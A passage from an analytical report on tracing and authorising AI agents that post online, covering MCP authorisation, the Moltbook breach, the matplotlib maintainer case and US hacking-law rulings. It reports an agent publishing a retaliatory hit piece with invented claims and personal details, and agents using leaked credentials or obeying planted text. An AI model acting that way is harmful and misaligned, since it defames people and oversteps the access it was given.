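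Meta says it disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks and cancelled the outstanding links. But on 3 June, *Hackers continue to exploit Meta’s AI agents* (Hutchinson, 2026) cited reports that the method still worked. Meta has promised to fix the address check before bringing the tool back.

### Standards at the end of 2026

The most concrete standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced as a common way to connect models to tools and data. A social network or scheduling tool could offer an MCP server, a program through which agents submit posts. The 28 July version of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. For web-based servers that support it, the rules build on OAuth 2.1, a draft update of OAuth 2.0.

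Under these rules, an agent's program should request only the scopes it needs. Each token must be for a particular server, and servers must reject tokens meant for other servers. If the bakery's agent connects to both a scheduling tool and an accounting service, neither can use the token it receives to access the other. Programs that run an MCP server on the user's own computer may instead take credentials from the computer's settings.

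MCP also has a procedure for an agent that needs more access. The server refuses the request and lists the missing scopes, and the agent's program should then seek a new token. The program asks for the old scopes along with the new ones to avoid losing earlier permissions, so permissions can pile up. The bakery's agent might start the day able only to post, request access to comments at ten and private messages at noon, and end with a token for all three. The owner should be able to refuse each increase, but she has to notice that the earlier permissions are still there.

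Tabata's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) describes the July changes as clarifications of established OAuth practice, with no fundamentally new concepts. Tabata sees this as a strength because companies can use their existing identity systems. Relying on OAuth also means that MCP's scopes share its limits. Ibrahim and Li observe that OAuth 2.1 handles delegation and scopes the same way OAuth 2.0 did, and Zhou and Zhang describe MCP's scopes as coarse.

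Work on identifying an agent separately from its user was less advanced when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April 2026. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, had proposed ways for an agent to act on a user's behalf without impersonating them, but relied on CIBA for human consent. At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, a draft called AIMS combined existing standards into a design for agent identity. The draft was an individual submission, and its security sections were unfinished.

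NIST is at an even earlier stage. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asking whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke its keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing that also mentions a planned demonstration project.

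In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST series on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permission. The NCCoE summarizes the comments it has received and invites more on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The page uses "SI" (super intelligence) where the concept paper used "AI". The centre has not yet settled the project's scope and plans to use the comments to draft a project description.

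## Tracing an agent's posts to a person

If the bakery's page publishes "Still queueing at Hartley's? Our croissants are better," the owner of Hartley's may want to know which account published it, whether a person or an AI model wrote it, and who was running the agent if there was one. The platform can usually identify the account from its own logs, but that doesn't establish who or what wrote the post, or who ran any agent involved. The bakery's owner could have typed it herself on an account with a bot label, or a marketing firm's agent could have written it on an account in the bakery's name. Even proof that a model wrote the post wouldn't establish whether someone had told it to.

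A platform can try to link each agent to an owner before it posts. Otherwise, people have to use the post to look for the owner. Moltbook, the social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, tried to record owners in advance. Two weeks later, an agent whose owner was unknown attacked a volunteer programmer by name, and he had to look for the owner starting from the post.

### Moltbook's claim process

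On Moltbook, an agent signs up by itself, and its owner confirms ownership afterwards. The site gives the agent an API key for posting, plus a claim link and a verification code to pass on to its owner. The owner opens the link and posts the code on X. Moltbook then records that X account as the owner's and shows its username on the agent's profile.

By April 2026, the owner also had to verify an email address. In Maples log's *Weekly Moltbook* (2026), an agent explains that it can't vote, comment or post because its owner, William, hasn't completed the two steps. It had been waiting nine days.

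The post on X shows that whoever controlled the X account accepted the agent as theirs, but it doesn't show who that person is. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that 30.9% of 18,651 X accounts that owned agents had no followers. Some of these may belong to people who rarely use X, but if someone opened an account only to claim an agent, the agent can't be traced to that person unless X knows who opened the account.

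The claim also doesn't prove that the agent writes its own posts. Moltbook accepted any request that carried a valid API key, so an owner could write a post herself and submit it with a short command. Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz, quoted by Fortune, said the site couldn't tell an AI agent from "a human with a script".

### How outsiders could post as any agent

Moltbook had also left its database open to anyone on the internet. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site's web pages contained a key to the database, and Wiz's researchers found the key within minutes. Such a key is harmless if the database has rules limiting what each visitor may read and change, but Moltbook hadn't set any.

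The database exposed the API keys of about 1.5 million agents, and anyone with those keys could post and send messages as any of the agents. It also exposed claim tokens and verification codes, so an outsider might have been able to claim an agent before its real owner did.

Outsiders could also rewrite existing posts, as Wiz showed by changing one. Moltbook's first fix, late on 31 January, protected the API keys but still let outsiders edit posts. Moltbook closed that gap 75 minutes later.

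A post under an agent's name from those days could therefore have come from the agent, its owner or a stranger, and someone else could have changed the wording afterwards. Wiz doesn't report how often this happened. Li also cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several viral Moltbook screenshots traced back to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on the site.

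Moltbook's 1.5 million agents had only about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 each. The site did not limit how quickly anyone could register agents, which allowed one researcher's agent to add a million users, according to Fortune. If the 1.5 million includes those users, a single test produced a large part of the total, and the average is a poor guide to how many agents a typical owner had.

### Inferring authorship from timing

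Ning Li of Tsinghua University tried to distinguish agents that posted on their own from agents that posted because a person had prompted them. The method uses OpenClaw's "heartbeat", a schedule on which an agent starts up and checks for things to do. Moltbook instructed agents to wait at least four hours between visits. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person might prompt it at any time.

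Li measured how evenly an agent posted with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by the average gap. If an agent's five posts are separated by gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, the average gap is 4 hours and the coefficient is about 0.2. If the gaps are half an hour, half an hour, one hour and 14 hours, the average is still 4 hours but the coefficient is well above 1. Li classified agents with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

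Li published two versions of the study five days apart, with quite different results:

| | 7 February version | 12 February version |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 91,792 | 226,938 |
| Fewest posts an agent needed | 3 | 5 |
| Agents classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Autonomous (below 0.5) | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Unclear (0.5 to 1) | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced (above 1) | 36.8% | 54.8% |

Li attributes the change to the longer observation period and to excluding comments from the calculation. Even the later version covers only 18% of the agents, because the rest had posted fewer than five times.

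Li tested the method by using Moltbook's shutdown after the breach as a natural experiment, an outside event that should affect two groups differently. The site went offline for 44 hours, by Li's count, and cancelled every agent's credentials, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concluded that human-influenced agents had returned first, and that irregular timing was therefore a sign of human involvement.

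That is weak support. If every agent needed a person to reconnect it, an early return shows that the owner was paying attention, not that she wrote the posts. The shutdown could also have caused the irregularity. If an agent posted exactly every four hours except during the shutdown, and its record had ten four-hour gaps and one 44-hour gap, its coefficient would be about 1.5 and Li's method would class it as human-influenced. Li's description of the calculation doesn't mention excluding the shutdown. Only agents that posted both before and after it would have this gap in their records.

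Li also gives two incompatible accounts of the restart. Li writes elsewhere in the later version that agents on a heartbeat needed no manual reconnection and resumed before the human-operated ones. The stated start and end of the shutdown are 68 hours apart. A length of 44 hours would fit if the shutdown began a day later, on 1 February, a date that also appears in the paper. Li finished the first version in under two weeks with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

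In the first version, Li also found that irregular agents were more likely to belong to X accounts without followers and to post promotional material, which supported the method. In the second version, which had more data, neither association was significant. Li had no posts with known authors on which to test the classification.

An agent can post irregularly for many other reasons. *Autoreflection* (2026), a study of three early Moltbook agents, mentions replies to other users, retries after the agent hits a limit, and a laptop shutting down. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined the posts and comments of the 100 most active agents. Ninety-nine had irregular timing, but their median gaps between actions were under four minutes. One agent had a median gap of 0.012 seconds across 58,995 actions, which is too fast for a person to do by hand.

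Regular posting around the clock for a week is good evidence of automation, but it doesn't identify the author, because an agent can publish automatically and still be following a person's orders. The bakery owner could write seven posts on Sunday and have her agent publish one each morning. Such scheduling may be why *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), which looked for human habits such as not posting overnight, found posting on Moltbook predominantly automated.

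*Behind the Prompt* (2026) makes the more general point that when people can instruct agents in private, an observer can't tell whether an agent acted on its own. A very fast reaction is a partial exception. If an agent responds to unexpected news before anyone could have typed an instruction, nobody ordered that particular response, though the operator might have told it in advance to attack any critic. A slow reaction doesn't show whether anyone instructed the agent.

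Timing is more useful for finding accounts that work together. Four Moltbook accounts posted 131,399 comments, 32% of those Li had collected by 5 February, and nearly all appeared on that day. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li attributes all four to one controller, but also found in the later version that their comments were unusually varied, which could mean several operators. The timing is strong evidence of coordinated scripts, but it doesn't show who ran them.

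### The matplotlib case

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, the Python charting library. In his first post about the case, preserved by Longterm Wiki, he wrote that by February 2026 the project was struggling with a surge of poor AI-assisted contributions and required any new code to involve a person who understood the changes.

On 10 February, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a change intended to make part of matplotlib faster. The account was ten days old, according to Longterm Wiki, and belonged to an agent that called itself MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh rejected the change because the project had reserved the task for human contributors. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had written up the task for beginners to learn from, which took him longer than making the change himself would have. The maintainers later decided that the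 improvement was too fragile to be worth adding.

The agent then published an article accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. It had searched his earlier contributions and found that the project had accepted a 25% speed improvement from him, whereas the agent's own improvement was 36%. In the article, the agent attributed the rejection to his insecurity and fear of competition, presented invented details as fact and used personal information about him from elsewhere on the internet. It posted a link to the article under its rejected code.

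*Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a second post on the agent's blog, describes these steps under the heading "Counterattack" and lists some of the commands. The agent later published an apology but left the article up.

Nobody knew who owned the agent. Willison concluded that it ran on OpenClaw, partly because its profile had crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, which OpenClaw users favour. That was a reasonable guess, but it didn't identify the operator. The Wall Street Journal couldn't identify the creator either, according to Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied*.

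Shambaugh publicly asked the owner to come forward, anonymously if they preferred. To prevent false claims, he asked the owner to send him a unique key in a private message, then publish the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would have proved that the person controlled the account at that moment, but not who had controlled it on the day the article was published or what that person had told the agent to do.

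### What the operator had told the agent

Six days after the article appeared, someone came forward anonymously as the operator. Shambaugh published parts of the person's statement on his blog, The Shamblog. The operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find and fix bugs, manage its own schedule and blog often about its work, including its dealings with people on GitHub. When the agent reported a comment on its code, they usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me".

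The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before publication. One part of this disputed denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the surrounding sentences suggest that the operator left out a "not".

The operator also shared the agent's SOUL.md, the file where OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality and standing instructions. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, call things out, champion free speech and not stand down when right. "The Only Real Rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game".

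A blog post about a rejected contribution was well within this mandate. The personal attack probably broke the rule against being an asshole, so if the denial is true, the article was unsanctioned. But the operator had given the agent a combative personality and told it not to ask before responding, which gave up the chance to read the article first and stop it.

The operator may not have written all these instructions. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md invites the agent to update the file, and the operator didn't know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared or changed. Some lines contain mistakes that look human, such as "Your a scientific programming God!", while others resemble AI writing. If the agent wrote "Don't stand down", the file is poor evidence of what the operator wanted, although the operator had let the agent edit it.

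### Why "the agent did it" is hard to prove or refute

A single message from the operator telling the agent to write the article would disprove the denial. Confirming the denial is harder, because outsiders would need a complete record of what the operator told the agent and a reason to trust that nothing was missing, and they have neither.

The account's activity on GitHub is public. Shambaugh examined it using a method suggested by a reader, Robert Lehmann, and found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The article appeared eight hours into that period. The Shamblog presents this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously.

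The pattern is good evidence that software was running the account, but it would look much the same if the operator had sent one short message telling the agent to write about Shambaugh. The agent wrote that about two hours passed between the code submission and the attack, which left plenty of time for such a message.

Shambaugh later set out three possibilities and estimated how likely each was:

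| Possibility | Shambaugh's estimate | Some of his evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the article without the operator's direction | 75% | Long articles appeared too quickly for manual work; the instructions fit the behaviour; the agent apologised and attacked nobody else |
| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous, waited six days and could message the agent throughout; the published instructions may be fake |
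| A person wrote it or prompted a chatbot by hand, with no agent involved | 5% | No earlier attack of this type; many supposed agents on Moltbook may have been people |

The low figure for a person pretending to be an agent seems right, given the 59 hours of activity and the AI style of the articles. Shambaugh's evidence for that possibility includes Li's study, which he summarises as finding that 54% of Moltbook activity came from people posing as bots. But Li found irregular timing in 54.8% of the agents that could be classified, which offers little support for the possibility.

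The other two possibilities are much harder to tell apart, because the speed and writing style would be the same whether or not the operator gave the order. The apology helps only slightly more, since an operator alarmed by the reaction could have ordered it too. A cryptocurrency named after the agent appeared within two hours of the story spreading, which might suggest a profit motive, but Shambaugh thinks opportunistic outsiders probably created it.

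In one comment, the agent said that its operator's advice to stop arguing with maintainers came after the attack, which supports the operator's account. But it also appeared to say that it had deployed itself and given itself the advice. A model can explain past events plausibly without an accurate record of them, so such comments need checking against logs.

Whether the operator ordered the article or the agent acted on its own matters for deciding what to do about such attacks. Better default instructions might have prevented the article if nobody ordered it, but not if the operator did. The answer could also affect a defamation claim. Shambaugh considers the difference fairly unimportant, because either way personalised harassment is now easy to produce and hard to trace. For someone in his position, the damage is much the same in both cases.

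### Which records would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence is private, and several parties hold different parts of it:

| Record | Who holds it | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login and request logs | Platform | Which credential and internet address submitted the post | The address may lead only to a rented server |
| Sign-up or claim details | Platform | An email address or linked account | The operator may have given false details |
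| Transcript of messages and tool calls | Operator | Whether the operator ordered, saw or approved the post | The operator can edit or delete it |
| Dated copies of the instruction file | Operator | What the instructions were on the day | The operator may have kept only the latest copy |
| Prompts and model outputs | Model developer, or the company hosting the model | What the model received and produced | The company may have deleted them, and a model on the operator's own computer leaves no outside copy |
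| Payment records | Companies that supply the server or model | Who paid to run the agent | The payer may not be the person who gave the instructions |

The platform's logs are the natural place to start tracing a post. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account so that a public record would remain. The timing of an agent's requests can also be a clue to which AI product made them. Kang and colleagues found that Claude's requests were fast and consistent, Gemini's were slow but consistent, and ChatGPT's varied much more. But a great many people may be using the same product.

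To learn whether the operator ordered the post, investigators would need the transcript or the model provider's copy of the prompts. The provider's copy is more convincing because the operator can't change it. In the matplotlib case, the operator had switched between models from several companies, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports. According to The Shamblog, this meant that no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

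Investigators might not need complete information, however. Each time a program calls a model, it usually sends the model's standing instructions and the recent conversation, so the company whose model wrote the article may have received any direct order to write it, along with the version of SOUL.md in use. The company would need to have kept that data and have a legal basis for disclosing it. If the operator gave the order earlier and the program had since shortened the conversation, the order might appear only in an older request.

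An operator who wants people to believe her later can keep dated copies of the agent's instructions and save the transcript somewhere neither she nor the agent can alter it. She can also send an outside service a hash of each transcript entry as it is made. If the hashes still match a year later, nobody has changed those entries, although she could have given another order through a channel the transcript didn't cover. A signed delegation would prove what she had authorised, but not everything she said to the agent afterwards.

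For the bakery, a dated instruction file and a saved transcript would probably be enough. They could show Hartley's that the owner had told the agent never to mention other bakeries, and that she hadn't changed that instruction that morning.

### Should owners have to register?

Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, and that require platforms to enforce this. Compulsory registration would be one way to make agents traceable. He argues that people behave better when others can connect them to what they publish.

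Ars Technica unintentionally gave him an example when it covered the case and attributed AI-invented quotations to him. Readers knew which publication and reporter to blame. The publication admitted the mistake and the reporter apologised. But at that point, nobody had taken responsibility for MJ Rathbun, which was still submitting code to other projects.

Registration would be most useful against careless operators. If Shambaugh's preferred explanation is right, this operator had no plan to attack anyone and wasn't watching the agent closely. Someone who could contact the operator could have asked them to stop the agent on the first day. A person planning harassment would be more likely to register under a false name or run an openly available model on their own computer.

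The privacy objection to a register is that it puts many harmless people at risk to find a few harmful ones. On Moltbook, agent owners' X usernames were public but their email addresses were supposed to be private, and the breach exposed both for more than 17,000 people. It also exposed 29,631 email addresses of people who had signed up for early access to a different product. A register with legal names would have made the leak worse, particularly for anyone running an agent that discussed their health, their employer or their government.

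Linking agents to named owners could reveal more about the owners than they expect. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* reports that people's traits carry over into what their agents post. An owner who has never written publicly about herself might therefore disclose something through her agent, and a public register would let readers connect it to her.

Names can also help harassers. The agent's attack on Shambaugh was effective partly because he contributed to matplotlib under his own name and had left a public record it could search. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but didn't publish them because he didn't want a witch hunt.

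A platform could achieve much of what Shambaugh wants without a public list. It could require every automated account to have a working contact, forward complaints without revealing the address, and suspend the agent if nobody replied. In serious cases, a court could order the platform to disclose what it knows about the owner. The platform would still hold sensitive data that could leak, but it could collect less of it and delete it when the account closed. A verifiable credential could keep the owner's name from the platform, though someone would have to be able to identify the owner if a court required it.

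This would have given Shambaugh a way to reach the operator, or GitHub a reason to suspend the account. But even a register with the operator's full name and address wouldn't have shown who decided to attack him. Answering that would still have required the transcript.

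## Whether the user's permission is enough without the platform's

The bakery owner may want an agent on her account even though her social network forbids it. X, for example, can suspend her if she lets an agent post by operating X's website, even if she asked for the post. It's less clear whether she or the agent's maker has also broken the law. The leading US case is about shopping, not social media. In August 2026, a federal appeals court sided with Perplexity, whose AI assistant shops on Amazon for customers against Amazon's wishes. But the court didn't decide that a customer's permission overrides Amazon's refusal.

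### Two questions in US hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main US federal law against hacking. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and victims can sue. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a law firm's briefing, lists what a plaintiff must show. The defendant must have intentionally accessed a protected computer, which in practice means almost any computer connected to the internet. The defendant must also have lacked authorisation or exceeded it, obtained information as a result, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

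When an agent logs in to an account, it can be hard to decide who accessed the computer and whether that person or company had authorisation. A thief who logs in to the bakery's account with a stolen password has clearly accessed it without authorisation. With an agent, either the owner or the company that runs the agent could be the one accessing the account, and the authorisation could come from the owner, the platform or both.

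Earlier cases mostly concerned authorisation. Power Ventures ran a website that showed a person's social media accounts in one place. Users gave it access to their Facebook accounts, and it sent promotional messages through Facebook. Facebook told Power Ventures to stop, but the company carried on. In 2016, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled against Power Ventures. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court held that a platform can revoke a company's access even if users willingly shared their credentials, and that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter is then unauthorised access.

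The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in Van Buren v. United States in 2021. A police officer had taken money to search a licence-plate database. He was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose, and the Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that a person exceeds authorised access by entering an off-limits part of a computer, such as a restricted folder, not by misusing information they are allowed to see. The bakery owner is probably not hacking if she reads her own customers' messages to plan a spam campaign, but she would be if she got into the platform's moderation tools.

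A company can defeat a hacking claim and still lose under the platform's terms, as happened in hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn. hiQ had collected data from LinkedIn profiles that anyone could view, and the Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that scraping public data isn't access without authorisation. The lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. The case ended in a judgment against hiQ that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

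### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an AI assistant. When a customer who is logged in to Amazon asks the assistant to find a product, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The customer's browser then sends the requests to Amazon. The appeals court concluded from this that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026).

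Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products wouldn't be authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to add a line of text to the browser's requests that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025. It argued that Perplexity was trespassing and that using "code rather than a lockpick" made no difference (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025).

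On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction (a temporary order that applies while a case continues) against Perplexity. She found that Amazon would probably win because it hadn't authorised Perplexity, regardless of what Amazon's customers had allowed. Her decision applied the rule from Power Ventures to an AI agent. According to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, the order barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's protected systems and from using or creating Amazon accounts for that purpose. The order also required Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained. But the Ninth Circuit paused the order on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

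Perplexity argued on appeal that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving a key to Perplexity, which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a report carried by Stockopedia. That comparison would have helped Amazon, but the court didn't adopt it. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

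### What the Ninth Circuit decided

On 4 August, the court cancelled the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims. The Act applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court read this to mean a person, which in law includes a company. It held that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The person accessing Amazon's computers therefore had to be either the customer or Perplexity. The court concluded that it was the customer, with the Assistant's help, because the customer's browser sent every request and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's.

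The court did not need to decide whether Amazon's refusal outweighed the customer's permission because, in its view, Perplexity had not entered the computers at issue and so needed no authorisation. The ruling does not establish a general right for users to send agents wherever they like.

The judges had to explain why Power Ventures didn't settle the matter. In that case, Power Ventures had directly caused messages to be sent on Facebook, and the court had assumed without much analysis that this counted as access. The judges found Comet more like BrandTotal's browser extension, which collected data that Meta had already sent to users' computers. Comet does more than that extension because it chooses where to click, but neither company's servers contacted the platform directly.

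The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The same definition of access applies in criminal cases, so Amazon's interpretation could have made people criminals for using an AI browser. Amazon's claim under California's hacking law failed for similar reasons. McCarthy notes that the California law is broader because it also covers causing access, but the court still focused on the person doing so.

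Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the court either. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, but the judges considered this argument weak and abstract. They also found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

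The result is sensible for Comet's customers, but the route a request takes is an odd way to decide who is responsible for it. Bristows' *Agentic AI*, another law firm's analysis, points out that the Assistant sent users' private account information to Perplexity's servers. Perplexity's system processed that information and selected what to click. If it had sent the same click from its own server, the result might have been different, even though the customer would have made the same request and received the same product.

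This distinction will also influence how companies build agents. In *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, Miller (2026) expects the ruling to encourage developers to run agents through users' own browsers and devices. That could be worse for security, because a user's everyday browser may also be logged in to her email and bank.

### What remains open

The judges wrote that they weren't establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Their decision concerned a temporary order, so it is a prediction about who will win, not a final judgment. It also applies only to hacking law. According to Cooley, the answer might be different if the company had more control over the agent or if its servers communicated directly with the website. Other federal appeals courts can interpret the Act differently.

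Eric Goldman, the law professor on whose blog McCarthy's article appeared, thinks the decision gives courts reason to examine exactly how a software maker helps its users. At some "currently invisible" point, he thinks, the company becomes the one accessing the site. He expects inconsistent decisions and high legal costs.

The court left platforms free to regulate access through their terms of service. A platform could sue for breach of contract or for trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's property, here the platform's servers. A contract claim is easiest to bring against the account holder, who accepted the terms. The ruling therefore protects Perplexity from one kind of claim but draws attention to its customers' possible liability, and Goldman asks where it leaves them. Most platforms would probably rather suspend a customer's account than sue.

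On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban. In the most recent reported step, Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns how Comet communicates with Amazon, because the August decision depends on that.

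Amazon had meanwhile blocked another company's agent without going to court. On 20 September, people using Muse, Meta's assistant, began seeing a message that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated terms they had accepted. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that passwords go into secure storage and the agent can't see them. Such a block takes effect at once, but Amazon has to recognise the agent first.

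### The same reasoning on a social network

Suppose the bakery owner asks an agent in her own browser to post the rye photograph, and her social network bans browser automation. If the agent works like Comet, she is accessing the network, and the software maker probably isn't. Because she has a valid login to her own account, after Van Buren, breaking a rule about how to use it looks more like misuse than unauthorized access, though the Ninth Circuit didn't rule on users' own liability. Her main risk is that the network will close her account.

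Her position would be worse if the network had already banned her and the agent logged in through a friend's account to keep posting. She would then be evading a ban as well as breaking a rule about automation. The friend's permission might not help her, just as Facebook users' permission didn't help Power Ventures.

If the agent runs on a company's servers, as ChatGPT's cloud browser does, those servers may send the post directly to the social network. This is much closer to Power Ventures, especially if the network has told the company in writing to stop. The company could reply that the account owner still gives the orders and is only borrowing a computer. Goldman compares the Perplexity case to an older copyright case, Cablevision, in which a court held that customers who pressed "record" had made the copies stored on a company's remote equipment. A court could treat a cloud browser the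 same way, but the August decision doesn't require it to.

A scheduling tool also posts from a company's servers, but if it uses an access token the platform issued, it starts with permission from both the platform and the account owner. The legal problem arises if the platform withdraws its permission and the tool's maker gets access another way.

The decision is hardest to apply to an agent that logs in unasked. Suppose the bakery's agent finds the password to Hartley's account in a leaked file, logs in and posts an apology for Hartley's croissants. The appeals court described a tool that depended on its user's direction, but here the owner didn't tell the agent to log in or know it had the password, and the software maker didn't choose Hartley's as a target. If the agent is only a tool, liability depends on whether a person or company intended the access, and perhaps none did.

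Hartley's would then have suffered a real intrusion that might not violate the CFAA. The answer could change if the owner had seen the agent use other people's passwords before and left it running, or if she had told it to "get into Hartley's page somehow". The first instruction to "grow our following" would probably prove little about her intent. Hartley's might still have other claims against her, such as negligence.

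The Amazon decision applies even less well to the OpenAI agents that used exposed credentials to enter online accounts during tests. OpenAI developed the model and ran the agents itself, so no separate customer had asked for help with a website. That makes it easier to argue that OpenAI accessed the accounts, but a court would still have to decide whether it did so intentionally, even though its staff hadn't told the agents to use those credentials.

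### Kerr's test for borrowed credentials

Orin Kerr, a law professor who has written extensively about the Act, returns in *AI Agents and the CFAA* (2026) to a test he proposed in 2016 for shared passwords. If an account holder gives someone her credentials, that person shares her authorisation under the Act "when—and only when" they are acting as her agent, in the older legal sense of someone who acts for another person.

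Kerr compares this to a house key. In one case he cites, a business owner gave an employee his key so the employee could feed his pets while he was away. The owner's permission covered feeding the pets. By the same logic, it wouldn't cover going in to read the owner's letters, even though the same key opens the door.

The company behind the bakery's agent would clearly fail the test if it used the owner's login to copy customers' messages and sell them. She shared the login so that the agent could run her page, so the company could not rely on her authorisation to use it for its own purposes, even though the platform's computers would accept the password. An employee who used the shared login to message an ex-partner would also fail the test.

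Posts the owner did not approve are harder to classify. When the agent publishes "Still queueing at Hartley's?", it disobeys her, but it is still trying to win followers for her. On a strict reading of Kerr's test, she has not authorised any act that goes against her instructions. On a looser reading, the agent remains authorised as long as it is working on her behalf, even if it does so badly.

The looser reading seems better for a criminal law. The strict one could make a badly judged post a computer crime, which would fit poorly with the Supreme Court's refusal in Van Buren to make authorization depend on the purpose of the access. Under the looser reading, the owner can still complain that the agent ignored her, and Hartley's can still object to the post, without anyone treating it as unauthorized access. But that reading shouldn't cover an agent that logs in with a password it found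 in a text file, even if it is trying to help, because the owner hasn't given it permission to use that password.

In the case of the voucher planted by a stranger, the agent logged in for the owner but then did what the stranger wanted. He tricked both the owner and the software maker, so it makes little sense to treat either as the intruder. The stranger is a better candidate, though he only wrote a comment and never held a credential.

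Since the Ninth Circuit's decision, the test would have to apply to the person or company behind the agent, because the software can't violate the Act. The idea that borrowed authorisation is as good as the account holder's own also conflicts with Power Ventures. It implies that a company acting faithfully for her should be allowed in for as long as she is, but under Power Ventures the platform can shut the company out while leaving her account open.

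### Should account holders have a right to delegate?

Perplexity wants users to be able to choose their own assistants. It says an AI assistant has "exactly the same permissions you have" and acts only at the user's request and on the user's behalf, as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*. It also accused Amazon of not believing in a person's "right to hire labor", according to Payments Dive. By this argument, the bakery owner should be able to use software to run her page, because she can hire a person to do it without the social network's approval.

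An employee doesn't have all of an employer's permissions, and neither should an agent. The bakery owner can delete her whole page, but she probably doesn't want her agent to be able to do that. A right to delegate would be more useful if it let her hand over only a few permissions, which in practice requires the platform's cooperation.

There are better reasons for such a right. Someone who can't easily use a mouse or read a screen may depend on software to take part in a conversation. A platform that can ban any agent can also ban its competitors' agents and allow only its own. And if any website could make its preferences about software legally binding, people might break the law while doing ordinary things online. Goldman raises this last concern, but also asks why the law shouldn't support a site that has clearly refused. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties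 Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of hacking law, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. That position is narrower than support for a general right to delegate.

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Platforms also deal with the consequences when an agent's credentials leak or planted text misdirects it. They pay to serve the agent's requests, but the agent doesn't look at the advertisements that fund the pages it reads.

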